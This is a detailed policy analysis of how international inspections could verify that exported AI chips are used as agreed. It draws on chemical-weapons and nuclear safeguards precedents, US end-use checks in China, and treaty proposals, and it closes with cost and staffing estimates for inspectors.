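Seals, cameras, network taps and record checks have to work inside the recipient's borders, where foreign officials have no right to inspect anything without the government's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. International agencies need consent too, and IAEA inspectors can enter a country because its government signed a safeguards agreement.

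The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over controlled chips in Johor, Malaysia, and can punish a company that misuses them, but it cannot send someone to inspect them unless Malaysia agrees.

### A company cannot consent for its government

A supplier can make an operator's promise to admit inspectors a term of sale, but that promise binds only the operator. In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began to let selected Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods, including chipmaking equipment, without a licence for each order. In return, these "validated end-users" had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials. In 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Commerce had started the programme without getting China's government to agree to the reviews, though Commerce called them critical to compliance. GAO recommended suspending the programme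 until the two governments had an agreement that covered it.

China's commerce ministry had meanwhile severely restricted foreign governments' export-control interviews and investigations in China without permission, according to FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program*. A company that kept its promise to the United States might therefore have got into trouble with the Chinese authorities.

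The recipient also needs a domestic law requiring private data centres to admit inspectors, because a government's promise to an agency does not by itself bind them. Australia's law on chemical weapons, in a compilation by the Australian Government (2014), provides for international inspections and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. Malaysia's planned disclosure law for data centres would be an obvious place for similar provisions.

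### The rights to negotiate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a useful model because its inspectors visit commercial factories that have trade secrets. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely inspects facilities that members declare. Any member that suspects a violation can also request a "challenge" inspection of another member's facility, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* contains the general rules on inspectors, records and interviews, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* contains the procedure for challenge inspections.

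| Right | What an agreement on AI chips must settle | Rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Declared data centres only, or also warehouses, resellers and suspected sites | Routine visits to declared facilities; challenge inspections anywhere in the country |
| Notice | How long, and when the state learns which site | At least 12 hours before a challenge team reaches the country |
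| Inspectors | Nationality, skills, and who may reject them | No nationals of the requesting or inspected state on a challenge team |
| Records | Which logs, invoices and customer files | Inspectors may examine records they consider relevant |
| Instruments | Who supplies and examines them | Approved equipment, which the inspected state may check |
| Interviews | Whether staff may speak alone | Government representatives are present |
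| Immunities | Protection from arrest, and for notes and devices | Similar to those of diplomats |
| Visits on suspicion | Who may request one, and who may stop it | Any member may request one; a three-quarters vote of the Executive Council can stop it |

Some of these terms would need changing for chips. Few data-centre staff would report secret AI training with an official from their own government in the room. An agreement could allow private interviews at the employee's request, though the recipient would probably resist. Immunities also matter, because without them an inspector who took away a copy of a server log could face charges under the host's secrecy laws.

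Under the convention, a state can reject a proposed inspector in advance, but it cannot remove one from the team after receiving notice of a visit. This is a sensible compromise because it lets the recipient keep out someone it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service without letting it use an objection to delay a particular inspection.

Challenge inspections, which are visits made on suspicion of a breach, are likely to cause the most argument. A state that requests one must identify the rule it thinks the other state has broken and provide the information behind its concern. It may send an observer, who can make recommendations to the inspectors but sees only what the inspected state allows. In a three-party agreement, the supplier could be the requesting state, since it will often hold the export records or intelligence that raise suspicion.

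No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that the procedure works comes from exercises. Members probably held back in part because a request amounts to a public accusation. An agreement on chips could instead give the agency a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, which it could use without accusing anyone.

### Managed access in a data centre

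Under managed access, inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see, so that they can answer their question without learning unrelated secrets. A challenge inspection has these time limits:

1. At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry, the state learns which site they want to visit.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
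3. Within 24 hours of their arrival, the state may propose a different boundary for the inspection, which must include all of the area they asked for. It must bring them to the site within 36 hours.
4. The two sides then have up to 72 hours to agree on the boundary. If they fail, the state's proposal stands.
5. The state must give access within the area originally requested no later than 108 hours after the inspectors arrived in the country.
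6. The inspection may last 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees.

Five days can therefore pass between the notice and the first look inside. The limits are much shorter at most facilities the state has already declared. Inspectors must reach the site within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the briefing may delay them by at most three hours. An AI chip agreement that copied these shorter limits would give recipients a good reason to declare their data centres, because disputes over boundaries would largely disappear.

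Inside the site, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, but its constitutional rules on property and searches may limit that access. It may also protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item is innocent. Most of the protective measures have a plausible equivalent for chips:

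| Measure in the convention | Possible equivalent in a data centre |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers | Put away customer contracts that have nothing to do with the check |
| Cover sensitive equipment | Cover network equipment but leave the chips' serial numbers visible |
| Log off computers | Turn off screens showing customers' work |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Report only whether any customer exceeded the limit |
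| Let inspectors choose a share of the buildings | Let them choose a share of the locked cages, racks or jobs |
| Admit only individual inspectors | Send one inspector into a government customer's area |

These measures could protect model weights, customers' files and names, and the layout of the site's security systems. Logging off computers would be harder to allow than the other measures, because a data centre's computers hold most of the evidence of how the chips are used, whereas those at a chemical plant are usually incidental to the inspection. The agreement would therefore have to list the logs that must stay available.

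Letting inspectors choose a few cages to open protects most customers but weakens the check. Suppose a hall has 40 locked cages, one of which contains forbidden work, and inspectors may open five per visit. They have a 12.5% chance of opening the right cage on one visit and about a 49% chance of opening it at least once in five visits, if they choose afresh each time. If four cages contain forbidden work, the chance of opening at least one of them on a single visit is 43%.

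Delay is a bigger problem for chips than for chemicals. Chemical residues can survive a hurried clean-up, whereas an operator can stop a job in seconds and delete its log. The operator could send the agency digital fingerprints of its logs every day, so that inspectors would notice any later change. Exit monitoring would also need to be stricter, because the convention exempts departing staff and their private cars from searches, and a car boot can hold many chips.

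The inspected state sees a draft of the report within 20 days and can ask the OPCW to withhold confidential information. But the report must include the inspectors' assessment of the access and cooperation they received, so a state that hides half the building from them will probably have to explain that to other members. The state's escorts can help prevent disputes over access. A guide by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells escorts to protect the facility's confidential information and to clear up doubts during the inspection.

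### End-use visits in China

US end-use checks in China show how much can depend on the terms of consent. After the two governments reached a limited agreement on visits in 1998, US officials completed 100 checks in China by 2000, according to the Commerce Department. But USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reported that China also frustrated US teams for years.

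In April 2004 China's vice minister of commerce and Kenneth Juster, the US under secretary responsible for export controls, exchanged letters on stronger procedures for end-use visits. BIS calls this the end-use visit understanding. It set out how visits should take place and created a way to discuss problems, according to the Commerce Department (2004). The text is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice China gets or whether it can refuse a visit. Juster said in October 2004 that visits had become more routine.

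The dispute over validated end-users ended in January 2009, when the governments reached a second classified agreement and US officials began their on-site reviews, according to GAO. But China's commerce ministry kept considerable control in practice. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily in 2022 that the ministry sometimes gave US officials only half a day for a check. By then China had scheduled no checks for more than two years.

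#### The October 2022 policy

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to penalise companies when their governments blocked checks. The law firm Akin Gump sets out the procedure in Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*:

1. BIS requests a check. If nobody completes it within 60 days, BIS adds the company to the Unverified List, a register of companies whose reliability it could not confirm.
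2. If another 60 days pass without a check because the host government has not cooperated, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

BIS (2022) changed its rules at the same time so that "a sustained lack of cooperation by the host government" could justify an Entity List entry. It added 31 Chinese companies and other parties to the Unverified List and removed nine that it had been able to verify. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days started that day.

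China soon began scheduling visits again. BIS completed more than 90 checks there in about seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). A BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) that the total for the policy's first year was over 130.

The policy probably contributed to the improvement, but China also lifted its coronavirus restrictions that winter. Matthew Axelrod, then the top US export enforcement official, credited the new policy in 2023. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reported that he later said the improvement began when the lockdowns ended. Because the two changes came within months of each other, we can't separate their effects using the number of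 checks.

BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List during the same year. Russia was already under heavy US sanctions for invading Ukraine, so its government had little trade left to protect by admitting US officials. The threat of such a move seems to work only on a government that still expects to buy US goods.

Consent to inspections also achieves little if the inspecting side does not carry them out and act on the results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that US officials conduct post-shipment checks on fewer than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. It also found that managers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not make sure that staff carried out the checks already open, or use completed checks effectively against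 potential violators. These failures are more serious than the low share of items checked, since most exports are harmless. In a separate report, the same office (2026) found that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks and did not always take enforcement action when a check ended without verification.

The 60-day steps would also be slow for AI chips. At 40% utilisation, 35,000 GB300s could do about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in the 120 days before BIS started the Entity List process. An agreement with a deadline of a few days for declared sites would leave much less time for training.

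### Why a recipient might agree

A recipient state would consent mainly to secure its supply of chips. In 2006 the US and Chinese commerce ministries jointly called full implementation of their understanding on visits "essential" to trade in civilian high technology, according to BIS (2006). Licensed goods made up only about $2.4 billion of the $41 billion that US companies had exported to China the year before. A country that wants to build large AI data centres depends far more on controlled goods than China did then, because the chips are the one component it cannot easily replace.

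Consent can also make licensing more predictable. The validated end-user programme nearly collapsed at the end of 2008, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*. After China agreed to site visits, BIS approved another Chinese company the following April and the first Indian one in July. A government that plans power stations and data centres years ahead would value a similar arrangement for chips, especially after the repeated changes in US rules since 2024. It would want the agreement to specify which inspection results guarantee continued supply, because otherwise it might accept inspections and still lose access to the chips.

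An agency could exclude the supplier's nationals from its inspection teams, as the OPCW does in challenge inspections. It could also clear a recipient of a false accusation more convincingly than the recipient could clear itself. For Malaysia and the four other countries that the November 2026 rule singles out as diversion risks, a favourable agency report could be the best argument for removing the licence requirement.

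### Why it might refuse

Few governments that import AI chips appear to have stated publicly which inspections they would accept, so the clearest objections come from older disputes over supercomputers, in which India and China rejected US demands as infringements of their sovereignty. An international agency would reduce this concern but not remove it, because foreigners would still enter the country's buildings and judge its conduct.

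A more practical worry is that inspectors will leak secrets. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for Washington. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, replied that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. A state that uses one data centre for both commercial and military work could have similar fears. Fixed penalties for inspectors who leak would help, as would meters that record only totals.

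A recipient may also resent unequal treatment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States is subject to the same challenge inspections as every other member, but under its export rules it inspects others without being inspected. In the 1963 agreement with Japan, the United States at least accepted some duties at home. A chip supplier could do something similar by opening a few of its own data centres to the agency, which would also give inspectors practice on the largest sites.

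A recipient state could object to inspections on data protection grounds, either sincerely or as an excuse. A data centre may hold medical or bank records from several countries, and an inspector who copied customer files could breach the privacy laws of all of them. Checks on the chips' location require almost no access to such data. For checks on how the chips are used, the parties could agree that the operator's computers calculate the usage totals and that personal records never leave the site.

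Finally, a recipient that can buy comparable chips from a rival supplier has less reason to put up with any of this.

### Iran since June 2025

Consent can also break down after decades of inspection. Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Before the attacks of June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how they lost most of that access.

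The IAEA's first losses came in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified, and stopped giving the agency early design information about new facilities. The agency also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety. Iran's law suspending cooperation with the agency followed on 2 July.

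That September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. Iran had taken none of them by mid-November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. It cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution against Iran. Even so, inspectors visited almost every undamaged facility at least once between June 2025 and February 2026, as Newsday reported. After new US and Israeli attacks on 28 February, inspectors got into only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

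#### What the agency can still say

The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The agency can also use commercial satellite images, which showed damaged buildings and regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

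The agency says it cannot provide any information on the current size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium. It does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks began first.

In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). The agency has lost the evidence it would need to rule out diversion, but it has not found that Iran diverted uranium. A supplier of AI chips might treat the same wording as proof of a breach, so an agreement should keep "not verified" and "violated" as separate findings.

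The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran replied in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), but this had not restored access by mid-November. That month Iran, Russia and China said inspections could resume fully only after hostilities ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attacks (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026).

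After a similar gap in access, an agency could recount a recipient's chips but would struggle to work out what they had computed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 35,000 GB300s could do 10²⁵ FLOP of training in a little over three days, so even a short loss of access would give the recipient enough time for a large secret run. Tamper-evident meters that kept recording while inspectors were away could reduce the uncertainty if they survived and the recipient later handed them over.

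### Is consent under pressure worth having?

A state that accepts inspectors only to avoid losing its chips has probably still given valid consent in law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. During negotiations in the late 1960s, some states wanted to include economic pressure, but the final article does not mention it. A supplier also ordinarily has no duty to sell, so if it offers chips on condition of inspection, a recipient that refuses is no worse off than before the offer.

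The objection is stronger when the supplier imposes the condition after the recipient has come to depend on its products. A government that has already built data centres around one company's chips and software cannot refuse as easily. The October 2022 policy also put pressure on companies that may have had no control over the outcome. Wilson Sonsini points out that it applied whether the company or its government had caused the failure. Yangtze Memory, one of the 31 additions, is state-owned, so its owner could do something about the failure. A private company might have been willing to admit inspectors but unable to get its ministry to schedule them.

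Reluctant consent can still produce useful evidence, since a serial number is just as informative when the host resents the inspection. A visit's value depends on whether the inspectors chose the site and date, had enough time, and saw the records they asked for. By that standard, 130 visits are much better than none, but a half-day visit on a date chosen by the host may be worth very little.

A recipient that agrees to inspections only to get chips has no reason to keep admitting inspectors once it can get chips elsewhere, so pressure is a poor basis for lasting cooperation. The supplier could make refusal less attractive by settling the conditions before the first sale and applying them to every recipient. The recipient would also have more to lose by refusing inspection if foreign customers came to prefer data centres that the agency had inspected.

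## How could the duties be divided in a three-party agreement on AI chips?

A recipient is more likely to admit inspectors it trusts, and a supplier will let another body take over its checks only if it considers that body competent. Someone also has to record each shipment before the inspection, and someone has to decide afterwards whether the recipient has kept its commitments. An agreement could give recording, inspecting and deciding to different parties.

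### The tasks and their conflicts of interest

| Task | Who could do it | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Declare shipments | Exporter and importer, through their governments | Both companies profit from the sale and may hide a diversion |
| Keep the inventory | Agency, from both governments' reports | The list is valuable to spies and to rival chip sellers |
| Screen users | Cloud company, with spot checks by the recipient's regulator | The company loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away |
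| Inspect | Supplier, recipient, agency or a joint team | The supplier may gather intelligence, and the recipient may protect local firms |
| Analyse | Agency | It relies on the supplier for tips and on manufacturers for technical help |
| Judge compliance | A board or panel | Members may side with allies and trading partners |
| Report | Head of the agency | The governments that fund the agency may press for softer wording |

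BIS currently writes the rules, checks compliance and punishes violations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) separates these jobs and compares them to taxation, where one body writes the tax code, employers withhold the tax, and auditors look for evasion later. In a three-party agreement, the two governments would set the conditions together, the supplier would keep its control over supply, and the agency would only need to verify compliance.

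The inventory looks like the easiest task to assign. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of who owns each chip and where it is as highly feasible, and think it would take less than a year. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, gives a low feasibility rating to a similar idea, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Krawec's doubt is about the lack of an international body that could demand such lists, and a three-party agreement would create that power for one recipient at a time.

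Krawec describes how IAEA analysts combine three kinds of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news, trade data and tips from other governments. They look for contradictions among the three and reach a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A database collects open sources twice a day and ranks them by likely relevance, and analysts then review the entries for their assigned countries. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent, so this part of the analysis could start before an agreement exists.

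The supplier's intelligence may be the agency's best source on smuggling, but the supplier chooses which tips to pass on and may have commercial or political reasons for doing so. The agency should therefore treat a tip as a reason to investigate, and base its findings on what it can confirm.

Inspectors should not also judge compliance. IAEA inspectors' findings go to a Board of 35 governments, 13 of which hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). A board that size is too large for an agreement between one supplier and one recipient. They could instead each appoint one member of a panel and agree on a chair, although the chair would then decide alone in a serious dispute.

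### The supplier inspects and the agency audits

The quickest arrangement to set up would leave inspections with the supplier. BIS already has some officers abroad, so the international agency could start with a small staff that joins some of their inspections and repeats others.

Suppose BIS makes 50 visits in a year and gets five wrong. If the agency repeats ten at random, it has about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. But this audit tests only the visits BIS made. If BIS avoids a site because the owner is a favoured customer, there is no report to check. The agency would need its own list of sites and the right to choose some for inspection.

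That risk is realistic because a supplier also wants to sell. In 1996, for example, the United States cleared the way for a supercomputer sale to a closed Israeli site. The recipient, by contrast, worries that the supplier will use inspections to learn about the recipient's companies or military. Having an agency auditor at inspections might reduce both fears, but the recipient would still have to admit the supplier's officials.

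Inspections between two governments can also break down when relations worsen. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. No third body had inspectors who could have stayed. START also let each side inspect the other, whereas a chip supplier may not let the recipient inspect it in return.

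### The agency inspects and the supplier keeps a fallback right

Under this design, which follows the 1960s agreements with Japan, the agency carries out the inspections, and the supplier may inspect only if the agency no longer can.

The agreement has to define when the agency has failed to verify a site, so that the supplier may send its own inspectors. The threshold could be, for example, two missed scheduled visits or 30 days in which the agency was unable to verify the site. Without a definition, the supplier could declare that the agency had failed whenever it wanted access. In the 1968 agreement with Japan, the agency's Board made that decision, which protected Japan but required the Board to admit its own failure.

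The agency needs the recipient's cooperation for future visits, so it may be slow to make an accusation that could end them. If the agency published how many visits it requested, how many it made and how many were refused, such caution would be easier to notice.

A three-party agreement can work even for a government that most of the world does not recognise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but allows the IAEA to inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States, and suggests something similar for AI. This matters for exported chips because most of them come from Taiwan, where the agency verifying them would want to record their serial numbers.

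The main drawback is that no such agency exists, and a new one would take years to hire and train inspectors. It could at first cover only the few largest data centres and leave the rest to the supplier. The IAEA's first safeguards were similarly limited, applying only to research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

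### A national or regional authority inspects with the agency

Third, the recipient's own inspectors, or those of a group of neighbouring states, could work alongside the agency. There are two long-running examples, both nuclear.

#### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has had its own inspectors since around 1960. They work for the European Commission and, unlike IAEA inspectors, have direct legal authority over nuclear companies. In 1990, for example, the Commission put a German fuel company under outside administration for several months after enriched uranium left its plant by mistake.

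When the NPT required Euratom's members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, they did not want to give up Euratom's own safeguards or go through every inspection twice. Under the compromise they reached with the IAEA, which took effect in 1977, the IAEA uses Euratom's work but must also make independent measurements and observations so that it can reach its own conclusion.

This often meant that one inspector checked a container while another watched. In 1992 the two bodies agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which one person would do each job and both organisations would use the result. They also began to share instruments, laboratories and training. The IAEA could then send far fewer inspectors to the Community, while each body still evaluated the evidence separately.

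Sharing inspections saves work but makes it more likely that a diversion will be missed. If two inspectors work independently and each has an 80% chance of noticing a diversion, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. If one inspects for both, the chance falls to 80%. Even separate conclusions are less independent if both bodies rely on the same camera. For chips, it would make sense to share routine work, such as scanning serial numbers, and have the agency repeat a random sample of it alone.

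The two bodies' priorities also diverged in the 2000s, when the Commission wanted to do less physical inspection and more auditing of companies' accounting systems, while the IAEA still needed measurements to reach its own conclusions. An agency that relies on a partner's inspectors therefore has to plan for the possibility that the partner will want to inspect less.

#### ABACC

Brazil and Argentina were rivals that had both developed uranium enrichment outside international safeguards. In 1991 they created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. Most inspectors work for their national authorities and join ABACC only for particular inspections, so its permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro can be small.

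A four-party agreement between Argentina, Brazil, their joint nuclear inspection agency (ABACC) and the IAEA took effect in 1994. The two agencies coordinate their inspections and share some equipment, but each must reach its own conclusions. The arrangement gives the IAEA well-informed partners, and it let each country see its neighbour's nuclear programme directly when trust was low.

ABACC's independence is easier to question than Euratom's. Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of its governing commission, so the commission could hardly rule against either country if its members followed their governments' wishes. And if both countries had something to hide, neither would have much reason to expose the other.

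The IAEA has not simply deferred to the neighbours' system of mutual inspections. In 2004 it had a dispute with Brazil over a new enrichment plant at Resende, where Brazil had put panels around its centrifuges to protect the design. The two sides agreed on a way to verify the plant without full visual access to the machines.

ABACC has nevertheless helped its members as buyers. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the main association of nuclear exporters, tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology and made the Additional Protocol a normal condition of sale. For the time being, it also accepted a regional system of accounting and control as an alternative, such as the one ABACC runs for Brazil and Argentina.

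#### Would it work for chips?

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are all subject to the November 2026 licence requirement, so they could in principle set up a joint inspectorate. Because they compete for data centres, each has a reason to make sure the others do not attract customers by checking less. But all four also earn money from Chinese demand, so they might share an interest in not looking too closely at customers. They would therefore probably be better partners for counting chips than for tracing who rents them.

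A purely national authority is quicker to create, and Malaysia will need one anyway if its planned disclosure law passes. It would have local knowledge and the power to compel answers. But if the government were responsible for a violation, it would also control the inspectors, so the international agency would need to be able to choose sites and samples without the government's approval.

For a recipient with a few very large sites, agency inspection with a fallback right is probably the best of the three designs, because it gives the recipient a neutral inspector and the supplier some insurance. A joint system makes more sense for a recipient with many smaller sites, because local staff can do most of the travelling. Supplier inspection is the weakest design in the long run but may be the only one available in the first year or two.

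### Which proposals tie supply to compliance?

The published proposals are for larger organisations than one supplier and one recipient would need, but several would allow chips only for states that accept some form of oversight.

Belfield's proposal ties chip exports most directly to an agency's findings. His International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI, monitor compliance with them, and help countries share in the benefits. He calls this a "dual mandate", after the IAEA's. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, "an NPT for AI", would prohibit its members from exporting large quantities of state-of-the-art chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that came into compliance could start importing again.

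Belfield proposes starting with a register to which as few as six companies would report: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A chain of custody would follow, so that if a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. This would give every company in the chain a reason to check the next one. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies at first, probably without China. He admits that large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits.

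Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. It would examine whether a state's laws and regulators meet an international standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Certified states could refuse to import AI-dependent products from uncertified states and stop exporting specialised chips to them. Belfield contrasts this with the agency he proposes, which would monitor individual firms and computing clusters, though he regards the difference as a matter of degree.

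The agency needs fewer inspectors if it certifies a whole jurisdiction, because it checks the national regulator and the regulator checks the data centres. However, even a good regulator can miss a site that breaks the rules. Withdrawing the certificate would also punish every data centre in the country for the failings of one, so the agency might hesitate to do it. If an export condition names particular chips and sites, those sites need to be inspected however good the national regulator is.

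Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civil nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and use measures such as chip export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. Access to chips is part of the bargain, but the proposal focuses more on what members would promise one another than on how inspectors would verify a shipment.

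#### Treaty drafts that would track AI chips everywhere

Two related drafts go much further because they are meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring.

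Chip rules proposed for a much more ambitious agreement could be useful here too. Under those rules, each state would give a technical body a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give the body 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and need its approval for the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until the body had certified their destruction. Sales to member states would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial.

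Supply thus depends mainly on membership rather than on a favourable annual finding. But members are constantly inspected, and a member must switch off its chips if the technical body cannot verify what they are doing, which is harsher for a recipient than losing the next delivery.

The drafts differ most in who is in charge. Scher and colleagues propose a council that initially has two members, the United States and China. Both pay the regular budget, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. The council approves inspections prompted by suspicion and takes its active decisions by consensus, so under this draft either country could apparently block an inspection of itself.

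*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead proposes a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and all the parties would elect the other ten members. A simple majority could approve an inspection based on suspicion, and every party would contribute to the budget. A recipient would probably have more confidence in this version, while the supplier would have less control.

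| Proposal | What the body would check | Link between supply and compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Firms and large clusters | Direct: no large chip imports without a finding of compliance |
| Trager and colleagues | National laws and regulators | Members could deny chips to uncertified jurisdictions |
| Chips for Peace | Mostly left open | Members would use export controls against outsiders |
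| Scher and colleagues | All clusters above 16 H100s, and chip production | Through membership, with chips switched off if unverifiable |
| If Anyone Builds It | All clusters above 16 H100s | Through membership |

### A shipment to a country with 100,000 chips

Suppose a recipient has five data centres with 40,000, 25,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 5,000 GB300s. The agency does the inspecting and the supplier has a fallback right. The country and its figures are invented, but a shipment might go like this:

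1. An exporter applies for a licence to send 7,200 chips, or 100 racks, to the third-largest site. The supplier state checks the buyer and attaches its conditions, which include a limit on access by restricted companies.
2. At least 14 days before the chips leave, both governments send the agency the serial numbers, the route and the destination. The agency can object if it has no access to the site.
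3. On arrival, the operator scans every chip and finds only 7,180. The agency asks both sides about the other 20. The exporter produces records showing that it had removed them as faulty, so the agency corrects the list.
4. Within 30 days, two inspectors visit and check about 290 of the new chips at random, enough for a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss.
5. Every 90 days, the recipient updates the inventory, and the operator accounts for its chip-hours and its large customers. Analysts compare these reports with power use, customs data and any signals from the chips.
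6. Inspectors make three short-notice visits to the site during the year and one longer visit to check the inventory.
7. At the end of the year, the agency drafts a finding for each site and for the country. The recipient can comment before the panel decides between "verified", "not verified" and "violated". The supplier receives the finding and the totals behind it, without customers' names, and takes it into account when it considers the next licence.

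An annual finding alone would be too slow for a condition on training, since a large cluster can complete a forbidden training run in days. The agency should be free to report a problem as soon as it confirms one.

Repairs could cause more paperwork than new shipments. One study of GPUs found a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, more than one a day. If each replacement required the 14-day notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues, data centres would constantly be waiting for permission. A monthly list of replacements would be more practical, with the broken chips kept in a sealed store until an inspector's next visit.

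#### How many inspectors would it take?

An inspector-day is one inspector's work at a site for one day. The estimate below assumes that inspectors work eight-hour days, take five minutes to check each chip, and aim to detect a 1% loss at each site.

| Work | Assumption | Inspector-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory check | 4 inspector-days per site | 20 |
| Short-notice visits | 3 per site, 2 inspectors for 2 days | 60 |
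| New shipments | 6 a year, 2 inspectors for 2 days | 24 |
| Audits of users and usage | 4 per site, 2 auditors for 3 days | 120 |
| Seals, cameras and meters | 2 visits per site, 2 technicians for 1 day | 20 |
| Total | | 244 |

If each day on site requires another day and a half of preparation, travel and writing, the total is 610 working days, or about three full-time staff working 200 days a year each. Three analysts would bring the team to six. At an assumed $300,000 a person, including travel, the team would cost $1.8 million a year, or $18 per chip. A small fee on each exported chip could cover this cost, and would also make the agency less dependent on either government's budget.

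Auditing records of users and usage takes nearly half of the inspector-days. This figure is the least certain, because a site with three customers needs far less auditing than one with 300.

A stricter aim, such as detecting a loss of 0.1% at each site, would require inspectors to check about 13,300 chips instead of 1,500 and would raise the total from 244 inspector-days to about 370. The number of sites has a much larger effect. If the same 100,000 chips were spread over 50 data centres and the agency treated each centre the same way, it would need more than 2,200 inspector-days. A supplier that wants to keep the inspection workload manageable could therefore insist that a recipient keep its controlled chips in a few large facilities, as Scher and colleagues also propose.

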